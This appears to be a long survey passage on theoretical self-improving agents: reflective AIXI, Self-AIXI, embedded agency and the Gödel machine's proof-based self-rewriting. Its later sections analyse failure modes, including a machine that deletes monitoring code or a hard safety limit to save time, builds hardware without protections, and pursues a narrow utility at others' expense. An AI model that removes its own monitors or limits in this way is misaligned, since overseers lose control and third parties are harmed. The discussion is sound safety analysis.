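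Two reflective AIXIs can therefore each have a hypothesis that describes the other. Before this construction, only small sets of policies were known to have this property. In a standard example, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to these beliefs is another policy of the same kind. Leike and colleagues point out that if the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set.

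But good predictions do not guarantee good play. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues describe a pair of reflective agents in which the first endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads. Each could win every round by changing its play. Neither does, because each has a prior that assigns a high probability to never receiving reward again if it deviates. Since neither agent deviates, neither collects the evidence that would correct this belief.

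This cannot happen if the players know the game. Wyeth and colleagues prove that such players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. In an unknown game, agents that explore by Thompson sampling also converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Such an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and then draws again.

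All of these results assume that every agent consults the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate players, since different reflective oracles can give different answers in the free cases. The assumption is more natural for one agent that predicts both itself and its surroundings.

Completing every hypothesis with the oracle also makes the probabilities of the next input always add up to 1. Reflective AIXI therefore loses AIXI's indirect estimate of its own death, which was the amount by which those probabilities fell short of 1.

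### Self-AIXI

A reflective AIXI could in principle predict its own actions, but it still plans as AIXI does, by working out the best choice at every future step. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced this planning with a forecast. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies that it might be following. It updates the second mixture on its own record of actions, as if it were watching someone else. Its rule is

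$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_{a} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Self-AIXI optimises only the present action. Each choice is at least as good as what the forecast expected, and it then enters the record, so the forecast gradually learns to expect these improvements as well.

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero similarly train a network to predict the moves their search selects, so that later searches start from better guesses. Catt and colleagues also compared simple approximations of the two universal agents in five small environments. The one based on self-prediction did better in three and equally well in two.

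Their main theorem concerns the gap between the best achievable value and the value of Self-AIXI's policy, both calculated with the agent's own beliefs about the environment:

$$E\left[V^{*}_{\xi}(h_t) - V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h_t)\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The average is over the histories that Self-AIXI itself produces, in any environment among its hypotheses. Self-AIXI should therefore do as well as AIXI in the long run, by AIXI's own standard.

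The theorem requires Self-AIXI's policy to be among the policies that $\zeta$ includes, so that the self-forecast has a grain of truth. Catt and colleagues gave no example of a set of policies for which this holds. Adding the policy to a set does not obviously work, because this changes the forecast, which in turn changes the policy. Reflective oracles solve this problem. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the set of all policies computable with such an oracle contains a Self-AIXI policy defined over that same set.

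Catt and colleagues also require the policy to be "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the agent's expected shortfall after the worst action it could take next must not be much larger than its expected shortfall after the action it does take. The permitted ratio between the two depends on how strongly the agent discounts future rewards. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each cycle of delay, the ratio must stay below $1/0.9$, or about 1.11. They conjecture that this condition holds outside exotic cases, but nobody has yet proved it for any particular choice of policies and environments.

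Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, argues that the assumption nearly presupposes the conclusion, and gives an example of how it can fail. An agent on an island would like to reach a better one. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the better island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI assumes it will choose to swim, so it values jumping in at 1 and jumps. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 40% chance of choosing to swim, it values jumping in at 0.4 and stays, so it never finds out that it would have swum.

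### Predicting oneself as part of the world

Self-AIXI models itself but is still a dualistic agent, because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Wyeth combines the three repairs in "self-reflective AIXI", which predicts actions and inputs as one sequence, uses a reflective oracle so that its own policy is among its hypotheses, and plans one step ahead.

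He illustrates the advantage with a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. The self-reflective agent can learn that it acts badly there and stay out. But the same doubt about its future actions strands the agent on the island. An agent can learn that something will corrupt it only if it doesn't assume it will follow its plans, but without that assumption it may miss plans that it would in fact have carried out.

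Wyeth tried to show that a modest amount of self-trust is enough. He proposed a theorem that, in a deterministic environment, an agent that is nearly certain it will keep choosing by the same rule will be nearly optimal. He has since marked the proof as broken. The agent may undervalue actions it expects never to take, and he doubts the theorem is true as stated.

With a reflective oracle, predicting everything together makes less difference than one might expect. Wyeth argues that the separate beliefs of Self-AIXI and the joint beliefs of his own self-reflective agent then agree up to a constant factor, so any history with nonzero probability under one also has nonzero probability under the other. The self-reflective agent can learn that it is not part of its environment, while Self-AIXI can come close to learning that it is part of its own.

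Meulemans and colleagues develop joint prediction for settings with several agents. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including how the agent acts and how everything else responds. The agent's probability for its own next action is its self-model, and its probability for the next input, given the history and that action, is its environment model. To choose a policy, the agent sets aside the self-model's prediction and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the environment model. Every possible history needs a positive probability, because otherwise the environment model would be undefined after an action the agent was certain not to take.

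These agents can cooperate where standard game theory predicts they will not. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Suppose also that an agent plays against a copy of itself and expects the copy to make the same choice with probability $s$. Its expected points are then $3s$ for cooperating and $s + 5(1-s)$ for defecting, so the agent cooperates whenever $s$ is above $5/7$, about 71%.

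A causal decision theorist would object that the agent's choice doesn't affect the copy. If the copy cooperates with a fixed probability $c$, defecting has an expected payoff of $1 + 4c$ and cooperating only $3c$, so defecting is always better. The cooperation therefore depends on evidential decision theory as well as on self-prediction. Meulemans and colleagues chose that theory partly because it permits cooperation and partly because the prediction models now used in machine learning also use conditional probability to estimate what follows from an action. They add that a preference for short programs encourages an agent to expect others to share its design, because a universe in which two agents share a design takes fewer bits to describe than one in which their designs differ.

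These agents also need a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues obtain it by extending reflective oracles to whole universes. They also obtain it with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which they prove exists. This is a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself.

### The agent as bits on a tape

In all of these designs, the agent still selects an action by its own rule, protected from interference by the environment, and the environment then responds. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) removed this protection by first letting the agent share its memory with the environment, and then letting the environment carry out all of the agent's computation.

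Orseau and Ring define a measure of intelligence for agents that are just strings of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Such an agent has only the time and memory that the universe provides, and any event that alters its bits alters the agent. An anvil falling on the agent needs no special treatment, because it is one more process that rewrites part of the tape.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that describing the agent as bits that the universe may overwrite seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they complain that this description assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. AIXI's formula specifies which action to take after a given history, whereas this description doesn't specify how the bits should represent the world or themselves.

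Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider the framework a better fit for the real world than the traditional one, but find a different problem. In a model based on formal logic, an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment can put off an important task forever, because it always concludes that a later version will do it.

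### What unlimited computation leaves out

Joint AIXI, reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI all have unlimited computing power. A reflective oracle makes an agent's beliefs about itself consistent by supplying answers that no real machine could calculate exactly. This idealisation leaves some problems of embeddedness in place, such as whether an outside event will corrupt the agent's actions, but removes others. Wyeth notes, for example, that an agent with AIXI's resources would have no reason to use a calculator or a scratchpad. He no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computation, though studying approximations of AIXI may help. Other research, such as logical induction, starts from an agent's uncertainty about the results of its own calculations.

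The idea of an unlimited embedded agent is also somewhat unclear. An agent inside a universe with limited computing power must itself be limited, so an unlimited agent can only be the end point of a series in which the computing power of both agent and universe grows. Wyeth warns that this end point may depend on how fast the agent's power grows compared with its environment's.

Wyeth and Hutter say the one serious limitation of reflective AIXI is that it assumes unlimited computation, which leaves unclear how the agent would approach improving itself repeatedly. A real program may rewrite itself to run faster, use less memory or search more cleverly, but an agent that already completes every calculation would gain nothing from these changes.

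## How does a Gödel machine decide to rewrite itself?

Unlike these universal agents, a Gödel machine can gain from a faster program, because it runs on an ordinary computer and has a limited lifetime. It starts with two subprograms that share the computer's time. The initial problem solver deals with the environment in whatever way the designers chose. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the software and a proof that running it now yields more utility than continuing to search. Once the searcher finds both, the machine runs the rewrite. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classifies the Gödel machine as a "proof-carrying gate", where a gate is any procedure that accepts or rejects proposed rewrites.

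### The machine's state and lifetime

Schmidhuber describes the whole computer as a string of bits $s$ that changes once per cycle according to a fixed rule $F$:

$$s(t) = F(s(t-1), Env(t-1))$$

The rule represents the hardware, and $Env$ is the state of the environment. In the string, the variable `time` holds the current cycle number, which the hardware increases by one each cycle. $x$ holds the latest input, which changes only after a program requests a new one, and $y$ holds the output. The software $p$ initially consists of the problem solver $e(1)$ and the proof searcher with its axioms.

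The searcher also has working memory, with a scratch area for temporary results, a string `proof` for the proof in progress, and a string `switchprog` for the candidate rewrite. A single bit, `switchbit`, starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the machine commits to the rewrite.

The candidate is a program that changes the software, so it can change a single number in $p$ or replace $p$ entirely. In one of Schmidhuber's simplest examples, the candidate only changes how the solver and the searcher divide the computer's time. At the other extreme, a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten years building faster hardware.

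The standard utility function is the expected total reward from the present cycle to $T$, the end of the machine's life. The designers may not know $T$ in advance, and the machine's actions may affect it. For example, Schmidhuber imagines a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, which ends when its tank is empty or after 100 years, whichever comes first.

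Because the sum stops at $T$, every cycle of proof search uses up time in which the machine could have earned reward. A method that becomes fast only after an enormous set-up phase would have low utility. The usual measure of speed in computer science ignores constant overhead, so it might still rank that method as optimal.

### Six groups of axioms

The searcher reasons in a formal system whose axioms are part of the initial software. They fall into six groups:

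| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the machine's state changes from one cycle to the next | If no jump is due, the instruction pointer rises by 1 |
| Reward | The value of inputs and the costs of computing and acting | When two particular input bits are both 1, total reward rises by 3 |
| Environment | What the designers assume about how inputs depend on outputs | The inputs follow some computable probability distribution |
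| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of strings | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 |
| Initial state | The contents of memory in the first cycle | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 at time 1 |
| Utility | The goal | Utility is the expected total reward up to time $T$ |

(The instruction pointer is the part of a processor that holds the address of the next instruction.)

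The initial-state axioms describe the software that contains them. This apparent circularity is harmless because, as the self-printing programs described earlier show, the software can include a short routine that generates its own text. Zhang and colleagues make the link to Kleene's theorem explicit. They start from their program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, and give it a proof checker as its test and a proof searcher as its source of changes. They prove that it makes the same rewrites, in the same order, as a Gödel machine with the same axioms and utility function.

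A Gödel machine can use formal proof in an uncertain world because its theorems can be about probabilities. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine proves that if certain bits of its memory and input have certain values, a particular input will arrive within the next 15,597 cycles with a probability above 99.8%. The environment axioms can range from the weak assumption that the environment follows some computable distribution to a description of an environment that the machine can predict completely.

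### Six instructions for writing proofs

The searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A technique can read any part of the machine's state, including the searcher's own code. Besides ordinary arithmetic, it can use six special instructions:

1. `get-axiom(n)` adds the $n$-th axiom to the proof.
2. `apply-rule(k, m, n)` applies the $k$-th rule of inference to the $m$-th and $n$-th theorems and adds the result. One such rule is modus ponens, which derives B from A and "A implies B". If the rule does not fit the two theorems, the machine stops the technique.
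3. `delete-theorem(m)` removes a theorem to free memory. Later steps can then no longer use it.
4. `set-switchprog(m, n)` copies bits $m$ to $n$ of the scratch area into `switchprog`, which makes them the candidate rewrite.
5. `check()` tests whether the last theorem is a target theorem and, if there is still time, starts the rewrite.
6. `state2theorem(m, n)` reads bits $m$ to $n$ of the machine's present state and adds a theorem that records their values and the time.

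A technique has no other way to change the proof, so every line is an axiom, a recorded observation or a consequence of earlier lines. The machine therefore never has to verify a finished proof separately.

The last instruction lets the machine add a line to a proof by looking up something it has learned, which ordinary logic does not allow. For example, the greenhouse program could read this morning's temperature from its memory and treat it as a theorem. The machine can also use the instruction to get a program's output by running it, which is sometimes quicker than deriving the output from the initial state.

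Reading the machine's state takes time, so the theorem needs the right time label. In Schmidhuber's example, a technique calls `state2theorem(6, 9)` at cycle 7,770,000. The instruction takes 5,555 cycles to check the request and read the clock, so it adds the theorem that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at cycle 7,775,555.

Some parts of memory change while the machine reads them. The instruction pointer, for example, changes with every step of the reading routine. `state2theorem` therefore first tests whether the requested bits would stay the same while it reads them, and adds no theorem if they might change. The machine can sometimes work out such values from its code instead, but it may be unable to determine others.

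### The target theorem

The statement that a technique has to prove compares two futures:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\mathit{switchbit}(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\mathit{switchbit}(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)\big]$$

Here $t_1$ is a particular cycle in the near future. The expression $s(t_1) \oplus (\mathit{switchbit}(t_1) = 1)$ is the machine's state at $t_1$ with `switchbit` set to 1, whatever its actual value. In that state the machine runs `switchprog`. On the right-hand side the bit is 0, so the machine keeps its present software, which continues to interact with the environment and look for other rewrites. The theorem therefore means that switching yields more utility from $t_1$ onwards than not switching.

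The formula includes the candidate rewrite only as part of the state $s(t_1)$, so a proof has to establish what `switchprog` will contain at $t_1$, along with everything else about the state that affects the comparison. The proof has to show which utility is higher, but it doesn't have to calculate either one.

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed form with $\ge$ in place of $>$. A machine using this form rewrites itself as soon as it proves that the change would not lower its expected utility, even if the change would bring no gain.

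### From proof to switch

The time $t_1$ is there because a proof about a machine takes time to write, and the machine changes in the meantime. Suppose a technique has written a candidate into the scratch area, copied it with `set-switchprog`, and proved a target theorem in which $t_1$ is cycle 50,000,000. The rest happens as follows:

1. The technique calls `check()`, which confirms that the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem.
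2. `check()` works out whether it can still set `switchbit` before cycle 50,000,000. If it can't, it exits and the search continues. The proof may be perfectly correct, but it is about a moment that the machine has missed.
3. If there is time, `check()` sets `switchbit` to 1. No other instruction can do this.
4. `check()` reads the clock repeatedly until cycle 50,000,000 has passed, which ensures that the bit really was 1 at $t_1$, as the left-hand side of the theorem requires.
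5. `check()` hands control to `switchprog`, which may rewrite everything except the parts that belong to the hardware, such as `time` and $x$.

The rewrite may replace the proof searcher, the axioms or `check()` itself. The new software may then decide on later rewrites differently, or stop considering them.

### Searching in phases

Schmidhuber's initial searcher goes through proof techniques, because a short technique can produce a long proof, much as a short program can print a million digits of π. His method adapts Universal Search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. AIXItl and HSEARCH use a simpler method, going through all possible proofs in order of length.

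Each technique $w$ has a weight $P(w)$. If techniques are strings of bits, the weight can be $2^{-\ell(w)}$, where $\ell(w)$ is the length. The search then proceeds in phases $i = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ In phase $i$ the machine takes every technique with

$$P(w) \ge 2^{-i}$$

and runs it for at most $2^i P(w)$ steps. If the technique stops, makes an error or runs out of steps without triggering a rewrite, the machine clears the scratch area and goes on to the next one.

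Take a technique of 10 bits that needs 1,000 steps to prove a target theorem. Its weight is $2^{-10}$, so it first gets a turn in phase 10, for a single step. Its allowance doubles with each phase, to 2 steps in phase 11 and 512 in phase 19, and each time it has to start again from the beginning. In phase 20 it gets

$$2^{20} \times 2^{-10} = 1{,}024 \text{ steps},$$

which is enough.

The total cost of the search depends on how much time all the other techniques use. They are self-delimiting, meaning that no technique is the beginning of another, and a result called the Kraft inequality implies that their weights add up to at most 1. Phase $i$ therefore takes at most $2^i$ steps. The first 20 phases together take at most

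$$2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{20} = 2^{21} - 2 = 2{,}097{,}150 \text{ steps},$$

apart from the time for clearing the scratch area.

The technique might write a 500-bit proof in 1,000 steps. A search through all strings in order of length might have to check around $2^{500}$, or about $10^{150}$, strings before reaching that proof.

In general, if a technique $w$ needs $f$ steps, the search takes at most a constant multiple of $f / P(w)$. The factor $1/P(w)$ doesn't depend on how hard the theorem is, so if we ignore constant factors, the search is as fast as the best technique. But the factor doubles with every bit added to the technique's length. If the technique in the example were 50 bits long, the search would reach it only in phase 60, after up to $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ steps, which would take about 73 years at a billion steps a second.

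The designers can shorten the search by giving promising techniques higher weights, or by adding useful theorems to the axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them. Schmidhuber considers the choice of these theorems the main practical question in building such a machine.

If a rewrite leaves the searcher in place, later searches can build on earlier ones. Schmidhuber describes a version that stores each successful technique where later techniques can copy it or call it as a subroutine. The searcher spends half of its time on techniques that begin with the latest successful one and half on new ones, so an unhelpful earlier technique cannot slow it down much.

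### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem implies that the machine is not greedy, even though the target theorem seems to compare the candidate only with the present software. A greedy machine might accept a small improvement that ruled out a much larger one. The optimality theorem holds for any utility function that the formal system can express, assuming that the system is consistent. Under these conditions, every rewrite that follows the proof of a target theorem is globally optimal, meaning that running the present `switchprog` has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one later.

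The proof is only a few lines long. At $t_1$ the machine has two options, to run the present candidate or to keep searching. If it keeps searching, it may find other candidates and run one of them, and the utility of this option already includes whatever they would bring. If waiting for a better candidate had higher utility, the target theorem would be false, and the searcher could not have proved it. (This last step relies on what the machine proves being true, for which consistency alone is not enough.)

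For example, suppose that the utility of the machine's remaining life is 100 if it never changes its software. Rewrite A raises this to 110 but deletes the searcher. If the machine keeps searching instead, it will soon find rewrite B, which raises the utility to 130. Since not switching to A lets the search continue, the utility of not switching is 130 rather than 100, and the target theorem for A is false.

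Suppose a different rewrite makes the same improvement as A but keeps the searcher. The machine will still find B, and its remaining life is worth 135 because of the earlier gain. The target theorem for this rewrite is true.

A rewrite that keeps the searcher therefore has an advantage. Schmidhuber expects that machines will often speed up parts of the searcher, or change the order in which it tries proofs, without abandoning the search. But if a machine does best by pressing one button as fast as possible, for example, it may delete the searcher to save time.

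Schmidhuber also expects that limited rewrites will often be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, it is 8:00 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that it should leave now and work out the route and tomorrow's plans later. He uses the relaxed target theorem here, under which a rewrite is optimal only relative to what the present searcher would otherwise do, so the agent does not have to prove that its plan for the evening is the best possible.

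### Why one proof covers the later rewrites

A learning system may also contain a second algorithm that improves how it learns, and a third that improves the second. In practice, designers stop at some level and leave the top algorithm fixed. The Gödel machine's software has no fixed top level, because the proof searcher is part of $p$ and techniques can prove theorems about it.

The left-hand side of the target theorem is the utility of everything that happens from the switch until the end of the machine's life. This includes the rewrites that the new software will make and any further rewrites that those make possible. One proof therefore covers the improvement and its effects on all later improvements. Schmidhuber describes this as all "meta-levels" collapsing into one. Zhang and colleagues likewise point out that the machine compares two lifelong paths, whereas a simpler design would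 compare the present program with a single rival.

*Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) answers the worry that the first rewrite might replace the proof searcher and allow destructive changes later. The machine makes the first rewrite only if it has proved that the rewrite is useful, taking into account all the changes that follow from it. This makes the proof much harder, because the machine has to reach conclusions about a search that hasn't happened yet.

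### Doubling the speed of a subroutine

Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that it is worth making one of the searcher's subroutines twice as fast, because the change would take negligible time compared with the machine's lifetime. He gives no figures, so the ones below are invented for illustration.

Suppose the machine works in rounds. In each round, the problem solver runs for 1,000 cycles and earns 1 unit of reward, then the searcher runs for 1,000 cycles, 400 of them in one subroutine. A candidate rewrite halves the subroutine's time to 200 cycles, so a round does the same amount of search in 1,800 cycles instead of 2,000. The rewrite takes 1.8 million cycles, and the machine has 9 billion cycles left at $t_1$.

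If there were no further rewrites, the comparison would be simple:

$$\text{keep the old subroutine: } \frac{9{,}000{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000} = 4{,}500{,}000 \text{ units}$$

$$\text{switch: } \frac{9{,}000{,}000{,}000 - 1{,}800{,}000}{1{,}800} = 4{,}999{,}000 \text{ units}$$

Switching gains 499,000 units. But this does not prove the target theorem, because the old software would also have kept searching.

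Suppose the old searcher would find another rewrite, B, after 1,000 more rounds. B replaces all the software with a program that earns 2 units every 1,000 cycles and needs no searcher. The old machine would reach B 2 million cycles after $t_1$. The faster machine needs 1.8 million cycles for the first rewrite and another 1.8 million for the 1,000 rounds, so it reaches B after 3.6 million. The target theorem is false in this case because the faster machine loses 1.6 million cycles of B's higher income, or 3,200 units, and its faster subroutine is useless once B is installed.

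If the old searcher would find B only after 100,000 rounds, the result is the opposite. The old machine needs 200 million cycles to reach B and the faster one needs 181.8 million, so the faster one leads by 18.2 million cycles, or 36,400 units.

The 200 cycles saved in each round offset the 1.8 million after 9,000 rounds. A proof of the target theorem must therefore account for any rewrite the old searcher might find in its next 9,000 rounds. It could show that no technique will finish a suitable proof that soon, or that delaying any such rewrite would lose less than the faster subroutine gains. Waiting 9,000 rounds would not remove the problem, because the same question would then arise about the next 9,000.

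A rewrite that takes less computation is easier to justify. If the change took 1,800 cycles instead of 1.8 million, the machine would recover that time after nine rounds. Schmidhuber's suggestion is plausible in this sense, but the proof still has to rule out a valuable discovery in those nine rounds or show that so short a delay wouldn't matter.

The example also assumes that the faster machine would find B at all, which needs its own proof. A technique can read the clock, the inputs and the software, all of which may differ after the switch, so a technique that works on the old machine may fail on the new one. The theorem to prove also changes, because the new machine has to compare B with its new software. The proof also has to show that the rewrites the new machine accepts will be good ones. The natural argument is that the new machine will have proved them good, but this requires the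 old machine to rely on proofs it hasn't seen, and Löb's theorem makes this hard to justify.

### How the design differs from AIXItl and HSEARCH

All three designs search for proofs about programs, but they need different proofs and use them differently:

| | AIXItl | HSEARCH | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a proof must show | A program never overrates its own expected reward | A program always gives the right answer within a stated time | Switching now yields more utility than continuing to search |
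| When the search takes place | Once, before the first action | While the best program so far is running | Throughout the machine's life, unless a rewrite ends it |
| What the design can change | Which program chooses the action | Which program calculates the answer | Any part of the software, including the searcher |

The Gödel machine's proofs can be narrower than those HSEARCH and AIXItl require. HSEARCH accepts a program only with a proof that covers every possible input, even if the user needs the answer for just one. AIXItl needs a proof about every possible history. The Gödel machine's target theorem is about one machine in one state at one time, so the proof can use whatever the machine has already observed.

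A Gödel machine can also use any utility function that its formal system can express and any environment axioms that its designers choose, whereas the goals and assumptions of AIXItl are fixed.

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, an early paper by Hutter, suggested that cleverer methods, such as heuristic search or advanced theorem provers, might replace AIXItl's enumeration of proofs. It also predicted that removing the factor $2^l$ from the computing time without losing generality would be very difficult. Schmidhuber's design leaves this problem to the machine, which may replace its own search method if it can prove that a better one is worth the resources required.

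A Gödel machine can use AIXItl as its initial problem solver. AIXItl would begin with a long set-up phase in which it gets no reward. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, with axioms that allow a short proof of this. The proof searcher, running alongside AIXItl, could find the proof and replace AIXItl before the set-up was over.

AIXItl does have one advantage over the Gödel machine, because its guarantee, described earlier, holds in every cycle once the set-up is complete. The global optimality theorem applies only to rewrites that the Gödel machine makes. A machine that never proves a target theorem never replaces its initial problem solver, however bad it is.

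## What does the Gödel machine's guarantee cover, and has one been built?

The global optimality theorem covers only rewrites that follow the proof of a target theorem. It doesn't cover changes that the initial problem solver makes to its own policy, which need no proof. The theorem depends on the axioms, the utility function and the proof searcher that the designers supply. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete implementation, although Schmidhuber and a colleague built part of one.

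### False axioms

For the theorem, Schmidhuber assumes that the formal system is consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the searcher could prove a target theorem for whatever program was in `switchprog`, even one that erases the memory. A consistent system can still prove a false target theorem if one of its axioms about the hardware or the environment is false.

Suppose a Gödel machine runs the greenhouse, and one of its hardware axioms is that a bit of memory keeps its value until a program changes it. The initial software stores three copies of the 40-degree limit and regularly compares them, which takes 5% of the computer's time. According to the axioms, the copies can never differ, so comparing them is wasted effort. The machine proves that it should delete the extra copies and the comparison, and spend the time on weather forecasts.

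In reality, heat sometimes flips a bit. In binary, 40 is 0101000, and flipping the first digit gives 1101000, which is 104. Although every step of the proof followed the rules, the program now heats the greenhouse to 104 degrees and has no other copy that would reveal the error.

The flipped bit can also make the machine's theorems contradict each other. A proof technique can use `state2theorem` to record that the stored limit is now 104, and it can derive from an earlier reading and the hardware axioms that the limit is still 40. From this contradiction, the machine can prove a target theorem for any candidate. The `check()` instruction would not detect the contradiction, because it only tests the form of the last theorem and the time left. A consistent set of axioms can therefore become inconsistent once the machine adds its observations.

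### Hardware that makes mistakes

Schmidhuber's remedy is to treat the hardware as probabilistic. The axioms would then give the chance that a bit flips, and the machine would calculate expected utility over both hardware errors and events in the environment. He considers this perhaps the most realistic version of the design, since all physical hardware makes errors. It would also prevent the contradiction in the greenhouse. If the machine has proved only that there is a 99.99% probability that the limit is still 40, a reading of 104 would be surprising but would not contradict the proof.

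However, the remedy weakens the guarantee. Schmidhuber notes that such a machine would have no certain theorems, only statements that are true with some probability, and that its proof verification would have to allow for this. He calls the extension straightforward but does not give a revised optimality theorem.

Small risks could also add up. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of resting on a faulty proof, the chance that 1,000 rewrites all rest on sound proofs is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Hardware errors can also bypass the proof. Only `check()` can start `switchprog` while the hardware works as described, but a flipped bit in the instruction pointer could send the processor straight to an unproved rewrite. The error rates are also axioms, and they may be wrong.

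### A badly chosen utility function

A proved rewrite can do harm even when every axiom about the world is true. Suppose the greenhouse machine's utility is the weight of ripe tomatoes it harvests by the end of the season, when its life also ends. Its present program would harvest 1,000 kilograms and take no more water from the village well than the rain replaces. A candidate rewrite would harvest 1,050 kilograms and leave the well dry. If the searcher would find nothing better by waiting, the target theorem is true. The utility function doesn't include the well, so draining it doesn't affect the comparison.

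Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group, acknowledge this risk in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, a paper in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011). They write that adding a proof searcher to an existing problem solver is "always harmless", because until the first rewrite the searcher only takes up a fixed share of the computing time. If that share is half, a computer twice as fast makes up for it. But they also caution that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend towards a poor program, so the word "harmless" is justified only for the period before the first rewrite.

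### Optimal for a given searcher

The theorem compares a rewrite with what the machine's searcher would find later, so what it guarantees depends on how good that searcher is. In the earlier example, rewrite A would have raised the machine's utility from 100 to 110 but deleted the searcher. The machine rejected A because the searcher would soon find the better rewrite B.

Suppose instead that the machine had a worse searcher, which would not find B or any other improvement before the machine's life ended. Waiting would then be worth only 100, so the target theorem for A would be true and A would count as globally optimal, even though it may not be the best program the machine could run. A poor searcher makes it easier for a mediocre rewrite to qualify.

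### What the machine may rewrite

Schmidhuber sees few limits on what a Gödel machine might change, provided it has a proof. Some of the rewrites he lists affect safety in ways the optimality theorem does not address.

The machine may change its axioms. Schmidhuber's example is a machine that replaces or extends them with theorems derived from them, so that later proofs take less time. If the original axioms are true, so are the derived theorems, and this kind of rewrite adds no errors. But it doesn't correct existing errors, because a consistent system cannot prove one of its own axioms false. The machine might still drop a false axiom for another reason, such as to save time.

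The machine may also change its utility function and its target theorem, but only if the old ones imply that this is an improvement. People often asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could switch to a bogus utility function that promised it huge rewards. He answers that it could not, because the switch would have to be good under the present function, which gives no value to unfounded promises. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber build this rule into their formula for utility, which always takes the utility function from the evaluating program and never from the state being evaluated. Otherwise the machine could rewrite its goal arbitrarily. The rule protects a harmful goal as well as it protects a good one. It also allows a successor to use a weaker standard than proof, if the old machine can prove that this would be an improvement.

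A more limited rewrite changes only the problem solver, for example to make it run experiments to learn about its environment. Schmidhuber points out that an experiment can have higher expected utility than doing nothing, even if the old behaviour turns out to be best. Whether the machine avoids dangerous experiments depends on its axioms about the environment and on whether the utility function counts the damage.

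In some environments the machine does best by deleting its proof searcher to save time. This helps safety in one way, because a program that no longer rewrites itself is easier to study. However, the machine would have the same reason to delete any monitoring code, or the 40-degree limit, if it takes time and adds no utility. Designers would therefore have to build the limit into the hardware or make the utility function heavily penalize breaking it.

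Even a limit in the hardware may not last, because the machine may acquire new hardware. In Schmidhuber's example, it builds a faster computer from physical resources in its environment. The original hardware prevents programs from overwriting the clock and the inputs, but the new computer might not have these protections. And unless the utility function penalizes using these resources, the machine has no reason to leave them for anyone else.

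### Improvements without proofs

A common objection is that most useful improvements cannot be proved useful. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks the time and memory to find a proof. He also accepts that someone could construct environments and utility functions for which no target theorem is provable.

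The objection is often based on Rice's theorem. A property of a program's input-output behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property. "Always earns more than the present program" looks like such a property. Schmidhuber concedes that on an extreme reading of Rice's theorem, only trivial improvements may be provable.

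He replies that Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. He adds that many published theorems about learning algorithms concern properties that are trivial in Rice's sense, and that researchers still value those theorems.

Both replies are correct. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but the machine needs a proof about only one candidate in one situation. If its lifetime is limited, it could in principle settle the comparison by working through every possible future, but in practice there are far too many. A greenhouse program that receives one bit each minute has $2^{1440}$ possible input sequences in a day, or about $10^{433}$. The machine needs a short proof that covers all of them. A limited lifetime does not guarantee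 that such a proof exists, and it leaves less time to search for one.

A more serious difficulty is that the axioms may omit the facts that make an improvement useful. Suppose the harvest was larger in each of the last 50 weeks when the vents opened an hour early. If the axioms state only that the environment follows some computable distribution, the pattern reverses tomorrow under some of the possible distributions, so the machine cannot prove that opening early is better under all of them.

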